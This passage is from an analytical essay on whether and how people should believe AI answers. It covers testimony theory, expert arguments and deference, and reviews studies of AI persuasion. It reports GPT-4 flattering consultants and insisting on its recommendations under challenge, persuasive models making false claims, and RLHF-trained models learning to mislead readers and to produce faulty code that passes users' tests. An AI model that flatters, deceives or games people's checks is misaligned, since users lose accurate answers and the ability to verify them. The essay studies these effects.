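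Discrediting the source also affects the two kinds of belief differently. In another of Goldman's examples, someone in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a person nearby describe the passing traffic. The listener then opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. They should stop believing the descriptions at once, because the speaker could not see the traffic. Learning something equally discrediting about whoever wrote a proof would be a reason to recheck its steps, but if the steps were correct, the proof would be as good as before.

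People form both kinds of belief with machines. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) describes believing his car's navigation system when it told him a road was closed. He also reports that he changed his views on affirmative action after discussing the effects of immigration with ChatGPT. He uses both cases to show that people acquire beliefs from machines that speak. But the navigation system gave no reasons for its claim, while a conversation that changes someone's political views probably includes some.

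### Whether an AI can testify

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions.

Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on more testimony. Believing someone is then an ordinary inference: this person said it, this person is usually right about such things, so it is probably true. "Global" reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while "local" reductionists ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, partly because people are far more reliable about some subjects (such as the music they like) than others (such as politics).

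A reductionist has little need to decide whether an AI can testify, since the same inference works for a thermometer. The user needs evidence that this AI is usually right about this kind of question. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a related view called reliabilism, on which an AI's outputs can be justified even if it lacks understanding or intention, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Unlike reductionists, who focus on the listener's evidence that a source is reliable, reliabilists focus on whether it actually is.

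Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that users can easily get such evidence. He goes through five ways in which people usually judge a claim they find online:

- They consider whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people talk but no independent model of the world, and so no concern for truth.
- They notice whether the author writes like an expert, which chatbots can do whether or not the content is true.
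- They ask whether the claim is plausible. This helps to rule out absurd answers, but a plausible answer from a chatbot could still be a guess.
- They test the source on something they already know. A human expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does, but a chatbot's reliability on one topic says little about the next.
- They compare several sources. Asking several chatbots adds little, and someone who consults traditional sources as well may not need the chatbot.

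For the test on familiar topics, Magnus used the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. When he asked ChatGPT about it directly, it replied that it had no information. If he first asked about a better-known related argument, the answer could be quite good, but ChatGPT then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A good first answer would have reassured someone who knew the better-known argument just before the errors began.

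His examples come from 2023, and current systems may handle them better. He also concludes rather quickly that accuracy figures are of little use because reliability varies with the system, the topic and the wording of the question. Human reliability varies too, and local reductionists respond by asking for more specific evidence. A user who has checked 200 of an AI's answers about geography has some reason to believe the next one, whether or not the AI is concerned with truth. But few users have done that kind of checking, and a developer's published accuracy figures are themselves testimony.

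Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think listeners have a presumptive right to believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to. This explains why a traveller can reasonably accept directions from a stranger in a foreign city. Reid defended the presumption by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, which does not obviously carry over to software. Critics find the presumption too generous to some sources. In Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook containing a report, apparently in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but no reason to trust it either, and believing it seems irrational. Someone using an unfamiliar chatbot for the first time is in a somewhat similar position, although they have probably heard that chatbots are useful and that they make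 mistakes.

Assurance theorists hold that telling someone something is more like making a promise than supplying evidence. The speaker invites the listener's trust and takes responsibility for the truth of the statement. Freiman explains that this and other mainstream accounts assume a testifier has intentions, can be held responsible, and can be trusted rather than merely relied on. If a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of it. On the assurance view, an AI's "I am sure that Lima is west of Miami" has the form of an assurance, but nobody has given one, except perhaps the company that built the system.

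It is not clear how much a listener loses without an assurance. In another of Lackey's cases, a friend tells you that an ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about the friend, her belief seems as well supported as yours. You can complain to your friend if the shop is closed, but that doesn't make it more likely to be open. The AI's user, like Evelyn, has not been given an assurance.

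Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that a person experiences much as they would a human's statement. He would trace trust and responsibility back to the people and institutions behind the system. His definition covers how someone gains knowledge from an AI, but as written it requires the statement to be true without requiring the AI to be reliable, so a lucky guess from a very bad chatbot would qualify. The category is more useful for describing the experience of users, who may respond to the AI as they would to a person even if they would deny, when asked, that it can promise anything.

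People wrote much of the text that developers train an AI on, so some of it is real testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a language model as inheriting artifacts of testimonial practice, but "not testimonial standing". Training probably preserves how people typically report facts better than it preserves who reported a particular fact or what later discredited it. An AI's sentence about Lima may therefore derive from thousands of human statements without giving the reader anyone to trace it to.

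Denying that AIs can testify does not settle whether users may believe them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that making an assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, but notes that this leaves open the dispute between reductionists and their opponents. If an AI's output isn't testimony, the natural justification for believing it is the kind reductionists require, namely evidence that the system is usually right.

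### Good arguments as a sign of expertise

A novice faced with two experts who disagree can try to judge either the issue or the experts, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman. Judging the issue is unpromising because the experts know so much more than the novice. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts, including their track records, credentials and biases, whether other experts agree with them, and how they argue.

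An argument can give a novice what Goldman calls direct justification, in which the novice has good reason to accept the premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. This is often impossible because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that they belong to the expert's field and the novice cannot check them.

But even an argument that the novice can't assess may give the novice indirect justification for believing its conclusion. Suppose one expert answers every objection, while her opponent leaves several of her objections unanswered. The best explanation may be that she knows more, which would make her conclusion more likely to be right. Goldman calls this advantage "dialectical superiority" and considers it a reasonable but fallible sign of expertise. He puts less faith in quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached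 witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

Indirect justification makes it harder to interpret experiments that vary the quality of an AI's reasons. Someone who rejects an answer because the explanation contradicts itself may have found the argument bad, or may have concluded that an AI that contradicts itself about Brazil's population probably doesn't know much about Brazil. In the second case, they used the content of the argument to judge the AI. So even a clear effect of argument quality would not prove that the reasons themselves had convinced people.

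Magnus argues that chatbots break the link between sounding like an expert and being one. He draws on Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between fluency in the language of a subject and the expertise of people who contribute to it. In humans the two tend to go together, because it is hard to learn to talk like a physicist without picking up some physics. A language model learns to produce text that resembles what experts write, and it can do this even when the content is wrong.

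This is a good objection to judging an AI by its style, but Goldman's sign is harder to fake. A system needs some information about South America to give a relevant answer to an objection about it. AIs that argue well are plausibly also more accurate on the whole, as well-informed people are.

Goldman's inference has two steps, from performance to expertise and from expertise to the truth of the conclusion. It can help a novice choose between two experts, but a user with one chatbot needs to know which of its answers are wrong. The chatbot may argue about equally well for all of them, as readers found with Theta, the fictional AI in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The researchers had asked for a defence of each answer, so the result is better evidence of what language models can write on request than of how they normally behave, but a model can evidently argue well for a falsehood.

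Goldman's experts also argue with each other, so an expert who makes a bad point risks having an informed rival expose it. Usually, only the user challenges a chatbot. If the user knows little about geography, the chatbot's ability to answer their every doubt is weak evidence that it is right about where Lima is.

Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's demeanour is an especially poor guide to credibility where people will pay well for a convincing demeanour, as in adversarial court systems. Training on human ratings could have a similar effect on AI, because developers have a commercial reason to produce answers that people like.

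### Trusting the premises and judging the inference

Many readers probably take part of an AI's explanation on trust and assess part of it for themselves. Suppose a reader who doesn't know which coast Lima or Miami is on learns from an AI that Lima is on the Pacific coast and Miami on the Atlantic side. The reader then pictures a map and judges that Lima must be further west. They have taken the premises on trust and assessed the inference. Goldman's account allows for this, because he accepts that a speaker's endorsement may help justify a listener in accepting an argument's premises, and still calls the result direct justification.

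In this case, what the reader took on trust is correct, and the mistake is in the part they worked out. The reader who was given the invented longitude reasoned faultlessly but was wrong because they trusted the AI about a number. Both readers examined an explanation and accepted the same false answer.

The inference may rest partly on trust too. The word "because" in the AI's answer implies that the coasts settle the matter. A reader who vaguely remembers that South America lies further east than people expect might set that doubt aside, assuming the AI had taken it into account. Even the reader would find it hard to say how much of the resulting belief came from the map and how much from the AI.

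### Whether an AI's word should replace one's own reasons

That reader let the AI's word override a reason of their own. Linda Zagzebski has defended something like this as the right response to a genuine authority. Under her pre-emption thesis, when an authority believes or states something, that is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. For example, a patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis should not then adjust it slightly towards their own guess.

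The main argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no geography questions, a reader is right on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the AI will be right on 36 of those. A reader who always follows the AI scores 90%, while one who sides with themselves in half of the disagreements scores 75%. Similarly, in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overruled the language model were right less often than it was.

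*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but rejects pre-emption, in which a user replaces their own reasons with the authority's verdict. Authorities can overlook things that a non-expert knows, and an AI's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything. Pre-emption can also trap people who trust a corrupt authority, and Lange thinks this is worse with AI because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a person might. And if the verdict comes without an explanation, a user who gives up their own reasons for it doesn't understand why it is true.

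He instead defends a "total evidence" view, in which the user treats the AI's output as a strong reason and weighs it along with their own reasons. In practice, the user should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations: the question is outside the area where people have validated the AI, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

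The track-record argument is weaker against this view than it looks, because it shows only that people shouldn't give their own opinions too much weight. In the geography example, a reader who weighs everything correctly will also side with the AI in an ordinary disagreement, since it is right in 36 of 42 such cases (86%). The two views lead to different answers when the reader has an unusually good reason for their own. Suppose they remember that Lima is almost due south of Washington, D.C., and that memories as clear as this one are right 95% of the time. If the AI disagrees, the reader is about twice as likely to be right as the AI is, but pre-emption would still require them to disregard the memory.

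Language models also give a reason to prefer total evidence that Lange's discussion of unexplained verdicts leaves out. If the AI's word replaced all the reader's other reasons, a self-contradictory explanation would not count against an answer, and it plainly should. (A defender of pre-emption could reply that the contradiction shows the AI to be no authority on the question, but the reader has to weigh the explanation to find that out.)

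Lange's default is still quite deferential, and its exceptions are hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Users rarely know which areas it has been validated in, and they can't easily tell what it considered, because if they ask, the reply is more text from the same source.

### How much a convincing explanation should raise belief

If a reader should weigh an AI's explanation as evidence, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the AI gives a convincing explanation when it is right than when it is wrong.

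Suppose an AI is right about 70% of the yes-or-no questions in a subject, and the reader knows this but nothing else about the answers. Before seeing an explanation, the reader should be 70% confident in an answer. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with a convincing explanation, seeing one should not change that confidence. For example, if 80% of both right and wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, then out of 100 answers, 56 right ones and 24 wrong ones will have one, and 56 out of 80 is 70%.

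Now suppose that 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78

The table shows the same calculation for 100 answers.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 63 | 18 | 78% |
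| Unconvincing | 7 | 12 | 37% |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The explanations help mostly by exposing doubtful answers. A convincing explanation raises the reader's confidence in the AI's answer by only eight points, while an unconvincing one lowers it by 33, enough that the reader should choose the opposite answer. A reader who switches in those cases will be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who always follows the AI.

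Even this ideal reader accepts 18 of the 30 wrong answers. When the explanations carry no information, a reader who has no other evidence and must choose does best to accept every answer, including all 30 wrong ones. So accepting a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that someone reasoned badly, whether they relied on the AI's record or on its explanation. It would be a clearer mistake to go from 70% to 90% confidence after reading an explanation that the AI could have written just as well for a wrong answer.

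The experiments suggest that explanations are often weak evidence that an answer is right, so Theta's should have had almost no effect on belief. The small study by Palod and colleagues is more encouraging. When people saw a one-sided explanation, they accepted about 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. If acceptance is a rough sign that they found the explanation convincing, then being convinced should raise confidence in an answer from a 70%-accurate AI to about 75%. The true figure could easily be higher or lower because the study was small, and people may have accepted answers for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

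Readers can't see any of these rates, so they have to guess from one explanation how often the AI would have produced one as good for a wrong answer. People used to human experts may guess too low, because a person who doesn't know the answer usually finds it harder to give a detailed case for a wrong one. This is the same problem as Magnus's broken link, expressed as a probability.

Readers can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who trusts the AI may find its explanation more convincing for that reason, as the heuristic-systematic model predicts, and then treat the explanation as further support for the answer. For example, a reader might start out 70% confident in an answer because of the AI's record, then move to 78% after reading an explanation that impressed them partly because of that record. They would feel that the reasons had convinced them.

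### Displayed reasoning as a source of authority

Many chatbots now display reasoning before the answer, which could affect trust in the AI as well as belief in a particular answer. In the example above, it might lead a reader to think that the AI is right 85% of the time when the true figure is 70%. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that displayed reasoning can have this kind of effect. They draw on other people's research and did not run an experiment.

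Lack and colleagues focus on reasoning traces, which they call chain of thought. A trace gives the model more room for computation and often improves accuracy, but studies have found that it does not always reflect how the model reached the answer. Users often see only a summary, or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues argue that because the text resembles a person working through a problem, it encourages users to see the AI as something that thinks.

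In their account, people defer when they also believe that the AI knows more than they do. Believing that it can think is not enough, since people would not ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. The belief that the AI knows more draws on machines' old reputation for precision and objectivity, and on the newer impression that AIs understand what they are asked. Users may then let the AI's answer replace their own weighing of the evidence, as Zagzebski recommends for real authorities, even though they lack good grounds to treat the AI as one.

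The most striking support they cite comes from an earlier study of AI explanations in medicine, in which some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants noticed a flaw in the reasons and took it as a sign of superior knowledge. If that is common, even a bad explanation could add to an AI's authority. But this was only some participants in one study, and people in the experiment with Theta tended to do the opposite when its explanations contradicted themselves.

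Lack and colleagues conclude that when people take apparent reasoning as evidence of understanding, it is "better described as persuasion" than as explanation. They describe something closer to cue deference, since their user accepts an answer because the AI seems to have reasoned, and may not have judged the reasoning.

The objection that chain of thought may be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, matters more when people trust an AI because it appears to have worked carefully. They are relying on the displayed reasoning as a record of what the model did, so they are misled if that record is wrong. Someone who checks the steps of a mathematical solution needs only the steps to be correct, even if the model reached its answer another way.

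There is little direct evidence on which of these users is more common. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw reasoning traces seem to have used some of the content, but they earned money for each correct judgement. A person who asks a chatbot a casual question about Lima has less reason to read the reasoning, and may notice only that the chatbot gave some.

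## When the AI defends its answer in conversation

Someone writing an explanation has to guess the reader's doubts, but in a conversation the user states them and the AI can answer them directly. For example, it might concede that South America lies further east than North America but still wrongly insist that Lima is west of Miami.

Each reply can also add new claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when AI systems argued about British politics. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, but spending a minute checking each claim would take more than half an hour, while the AI wrote its next reply in less than a second. A user may therefore accept an answer they still doubt because they have run out of patience, not because they trust the AI or find its reasons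 good.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A study of management consultants suggests that an AI may argue hard for its answer even when nobody has asked it to persuade. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues reported the study in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and Walsh describes it in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. According to Walsh, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded every exchange, with 4,339 prompts in total, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so both figures could be right if only 72 of the 244 did so.

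The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- Ethos, or credibility: GPT-4 apologised for an error but treated it as minor, or made a show of its calculations.
- Logos, or logic: it produced comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its original recommendation.
- Pathos, or emotion: it agreed with the user, copied their language and wrote about what "we" should do.

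According to a summary on the website State of AI, the researchers distinguished 14 tactics within these groups. When consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or argued for an alternative, GPT-4 first responded with more statistics for the same conclusion. If a consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mixture of all three appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

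The study shows how GPT-4 replied, but it can't show how the replies affected the consultants. The researchers did not assign anyone to challenge GPT-4 more or less often, so the consultants who pushed hardest may have been those who had received the worst answers. They also didn't compare these replies with neutral ones, which might have been just as persuasive. State of AI concludes that the validators who push hardest are the most likely to give in. That conclusion would require evidence about which consultants changed their minds, because someone can read three increasingly pushy replies and reject them all.

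The coding also makes it hard not to find persuasion, because it counts calculations and reasons as tactics. If a consultant asks GPT-4 how it reached a figure, an honest answer will contain both. A sound defence of a correct recommendation would contain many of the same tactics.

Downes (2026) makes a similar objection: language models imitate how people respond when told to "validate" an answer, and people may respond by justifying it. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doubts that the business case has a right answer. This doubt is less convincing if, as State of AI reports, the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, because that implies they had an answer in mind.

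Even if the replies did lead consultants to accept bad recommendations, they may have either persuaded the consultants or worn them down. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that a flood of unrequested data could overwhelm users and convince them to override their own judgement. Randazzo similarly describes a person who is persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output. In the heuristic-systematic model, a persuaded consultant has reached the level of confidence they wanted, while a worn-down one has given up before reaching it. Either consultant could end the conversation with "fine, let's go with that", so a transcript with that ending doesn't show which one happened.

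### Taking the facts out of the argument

Experiments on deliberate persuasion can separate causes that the consultant study could not. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their belief with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards (Science News, *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*), but earlier attempts to correct such beliefs typically had modest effects.

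The researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI, so people might have deferred to a source they considered impartial. They might also have changed their minds because they enjoyed a patient conversation, or because of the evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by removing one possible cause at a time.

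In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 summarised the belief in a sentence, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. One group had the original kind of conversation. Other groups had a version in which:

- the researchers announced that the AI would try to change the participant's mind
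- the researchers presented the exchange as a debate
- the AI had instructions to inform rather than persuade
- the AI wrote replies about half as long
- the AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false.

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. People in that group still got the AI's verdict, along with whatever rapport or storytelling it could offer. If they had simply been deferring to the AI, the verdict should have produced most of the effect, as it did for the radiologists who saw a bare label.

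The difference may come from how strong people's initial opinions were. Participants in the experiments on labels and factual questions often had only a weak opinion, so an unexplained answer could sway them. Someone who has believed in a conspiracy for years has little reason to give it up just because a chatbot says it is false.

The other ingredients may still matter somewhat. Each altered version had 127 to 164 participants, which gave the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. They could easily have missed a change that reduced it by a quarter.

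*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested deference more directly by changing the label. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs even though people perceive them as AI.

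These results count against the idea that people changed their minds because the source was a machine. But they don't show that trust was unimportant, since many people trust AI as well as experts. A better test of trust would include a source that people think is unreliable. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* comes closer to that test. In this study, ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

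Participants may also have trusted the AI's facts, even if they judged for themselves whether those facts undermined the theory. Removing the facts removes both the reasoning and any claims people accepted on trust, so the experiment shows that people respond to the content, but not that they checked it.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied opinions about 707 political issues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

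The researchers also tested different persuasion strategies. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques human campaigners use, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to information about the person added less than half a point on average.

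Strategies that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Many of the extra claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

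When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so lying may not be what persuades people. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model asked for more facts runs short of true ones. Either way, the answers that seem best supported to an ordinary user may contain the most errors.

In the same experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which had 903 participants, a single message worked as well as a conversation. But those participants had already written out their reasons for believing the theory, and the AI tailored its message to those reasons. Conversation may therefore help mainly because it lets the AI make more claims and find out what the user doubts. If so, a single reply might have much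 of the same effect on a user who explains their objection in the first message.

### AI against expert persuaders

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026, they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was human or AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the political issues and researched them for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000.

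The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of this, they were still about 4 points behind. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost at once, and the debaters matched it only when the researchers made it write like a debater, with replies of about 55 words after about a minute and a half.

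The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it doesn't prove that the claims were responsible.

It is also unclear why making more claims would help persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little support, that a longer list is more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing, or that people take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only the last would be cue deference. People were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

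Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions based on cues fade faster than opinions based on careful thought. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so at least as large a share of the AI's effect remained as of the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against the idea that people had evaluated the AI's long messages less thoroughly, but the evidence is weak because so little of either effect was left.

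Because participants did not know who was an AI, the lead is unlikely to come mainly from respect for machines, though some may have guessed because the AI could write 294 words in a second. AI also had a greater effect on behaviour. In another experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

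### Why these results may not apply to an ordinary assistant

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the conclusion and told the AI to argue for it. When someone asks an assistant where Lima is, nobody has decided in advance what they should believe. An assistant may also back down when challenged. *Persuade AIs*, a talk on persuading language models, describes a change in OpenAI's guidance on how its models should respond to a user who believes the earth is flat. The model declined to agree in the earlier example response, but in the later one it replied that everyone is entitled to their own belief and "I'm not here to persuade you".

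Neither kind of experiment measures overreliance, because political opinions mostly have no right answer and giving up a false conspiracy theory is an improvement. The participants also began with a view for the AI to argue against. A user with no opinion about Lima might accept an answer without any argument, and if so, these experiments would exaggerate how much argument matters in everyday use.

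However, an AI can change minds without instructions to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, the version instructed to inform was about as effective as the original, though it still had to supply counterarguments and so was not quite an ordinary assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots without instructions to persuade, as evidence that everyday exchanges can shift political views. It remains uncertain how strongly an assistant's defence of a wrong factual answer affects someone who came to it with a question.

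### Training that rewards convincing answers

An assistant might also learn to be convincing without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If the judges sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, training can reward the model for seeming correct even when it is wrong.

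Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small, now old models. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. They then paid 35 experienced readers to pick the correct option, with a bonus if they were right.

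Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but it raised the share of answers that readers approved by 6 to 9 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 65% of its answers after the first kind of training, up from 41%, and 70% after the second, up from 47%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws.

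The readers had three minutes for each question, and the passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words. Few people could read that much in the time, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's account of the passage. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people judge arguments they can't fully check, as many chatbot users do.

A second experiment, on computer programs, suggests that a model can mislead people without persuading them. The researchers rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, because student programmers had tended to check programs that way. The students accepted 18 percentage points more of the model's faulty programs after this training. Some of these programs passed every test the students wrote, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The programs came with no argument that they were correct, so the model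 had become better at passing people's checks rather than at arguing for its answers.

Later evidence also suggests this effect but does not show how often ordinary training produces it. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of open-source models. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. That training aimed at persuasion, whereas OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o presumably had broader aims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so it is unclear whether training for human approval caused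 these differences.

The same caution applies to the consultant study. Hila Lifshitz, one of its authors, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". Transcripts can show that GPT-4 flattered people and stuck to its answer, but they can't show which part of its design caused this.

### Whether persuasion needs an intention

Many definitions of persuasion require the sender to intend it, with good reason. If a misprinted timetable makes travellers believe that a train leaves at nine, few people would say that the timetable persuaded them. Under such definitions, the researchers in the experiments on politics and conspiracies were the persuaders, and the AI was their instrument, as a leaflet would be. The Lima answer would not be persuasion, because nobody wanted the user to believe it.

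One reply is that the intention lies with the people who built the system. Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026) argues that every design decision carries an intent to influence behaviour. A company may well intend its chatbot to sound helpful and keep people using it, but that doesn't mean it intends them to believe a false claim, such as that Lima is west of Miami, and it would probably prefer that they didn't. Wen and colleagues accordingly call what they found "unintended" sophistry.

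Another reply is that selection can produce some of the same effects as intention. A harmless hoverfly has stripes like a wasp's because they put predators off, although neither the fly nor anyone else planned it. If training favours text that people approve of, a model's arguments may be convincing for a similar reason. The blog A Future Worth Thinking About describes a language model's purpose as producing something answer-shaped that a person is likely to accept, rather than telling the truth or lying. Selection distinguishes a chatbot's answer from a misprinted timetable, since nobody selected the misprint for being believable.

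The comparison depends on what the training rewarded. Training on human approval also rewards correct answers when the judges can recognise them. An argument about a city's longitude may be convincing because training selected for convincing text, or because the model reproduced a mistake that people often make. A user can't tell which, and even the developer might struggle to.

Defining persuasion by its effect avoids these problems. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to persuade and one told to inform both used evidence and changed beliefs by similar amounts. A definition that requires intention might count only the first AI's conversations as persuasion, even if two participants, one from each group, had read nearly the same reasons and responded in the same way. Costello and colleagues could measure the change in belief without deciding whether the AI or its designers intended to persuade.

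The disadvantage of a definition by effect alone is that the timetable counts as persuasion again. The definition could exclude it by requiring that people change their minds because they find the stated reasons good. But then whether a case counts as persuasion depends on how the user reached the belief, which we can't learn from the sender's intention. Someone who pictures the map and agrees that Lima is west of Miami has followed the same reasoning whether the argument came from a con artist, from training on human ratings or from an innocent mistake. Intention matters more for deciding who is responsible.

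## Competing classifications and the tests that could decide between them

If what matters is how the user reached the belief, researchers need a way to find that out. They do not yet agree on what to call the ordinary case, in which an AI gives a wrong answer with reasons and someone accepts it. Some treat it as automation bias, some treat it as persuasion, and others have coined terms such as "cognitive surrender" and "epistemia". Perhaps no single term fits, because people accept wrong answers for different reasons.

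Automation bias and persuasion are competing explanations only if persuasion means being convinced by the stated reasons. In Petty and Cacioppo's broader sense, someone who believes an answer because an AI gave it has also been persuaded.

### The case for automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a passage headed "Automation bias persists with new AI tools". It defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and discusses chatbots alongside aviation and medical diagnosis. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

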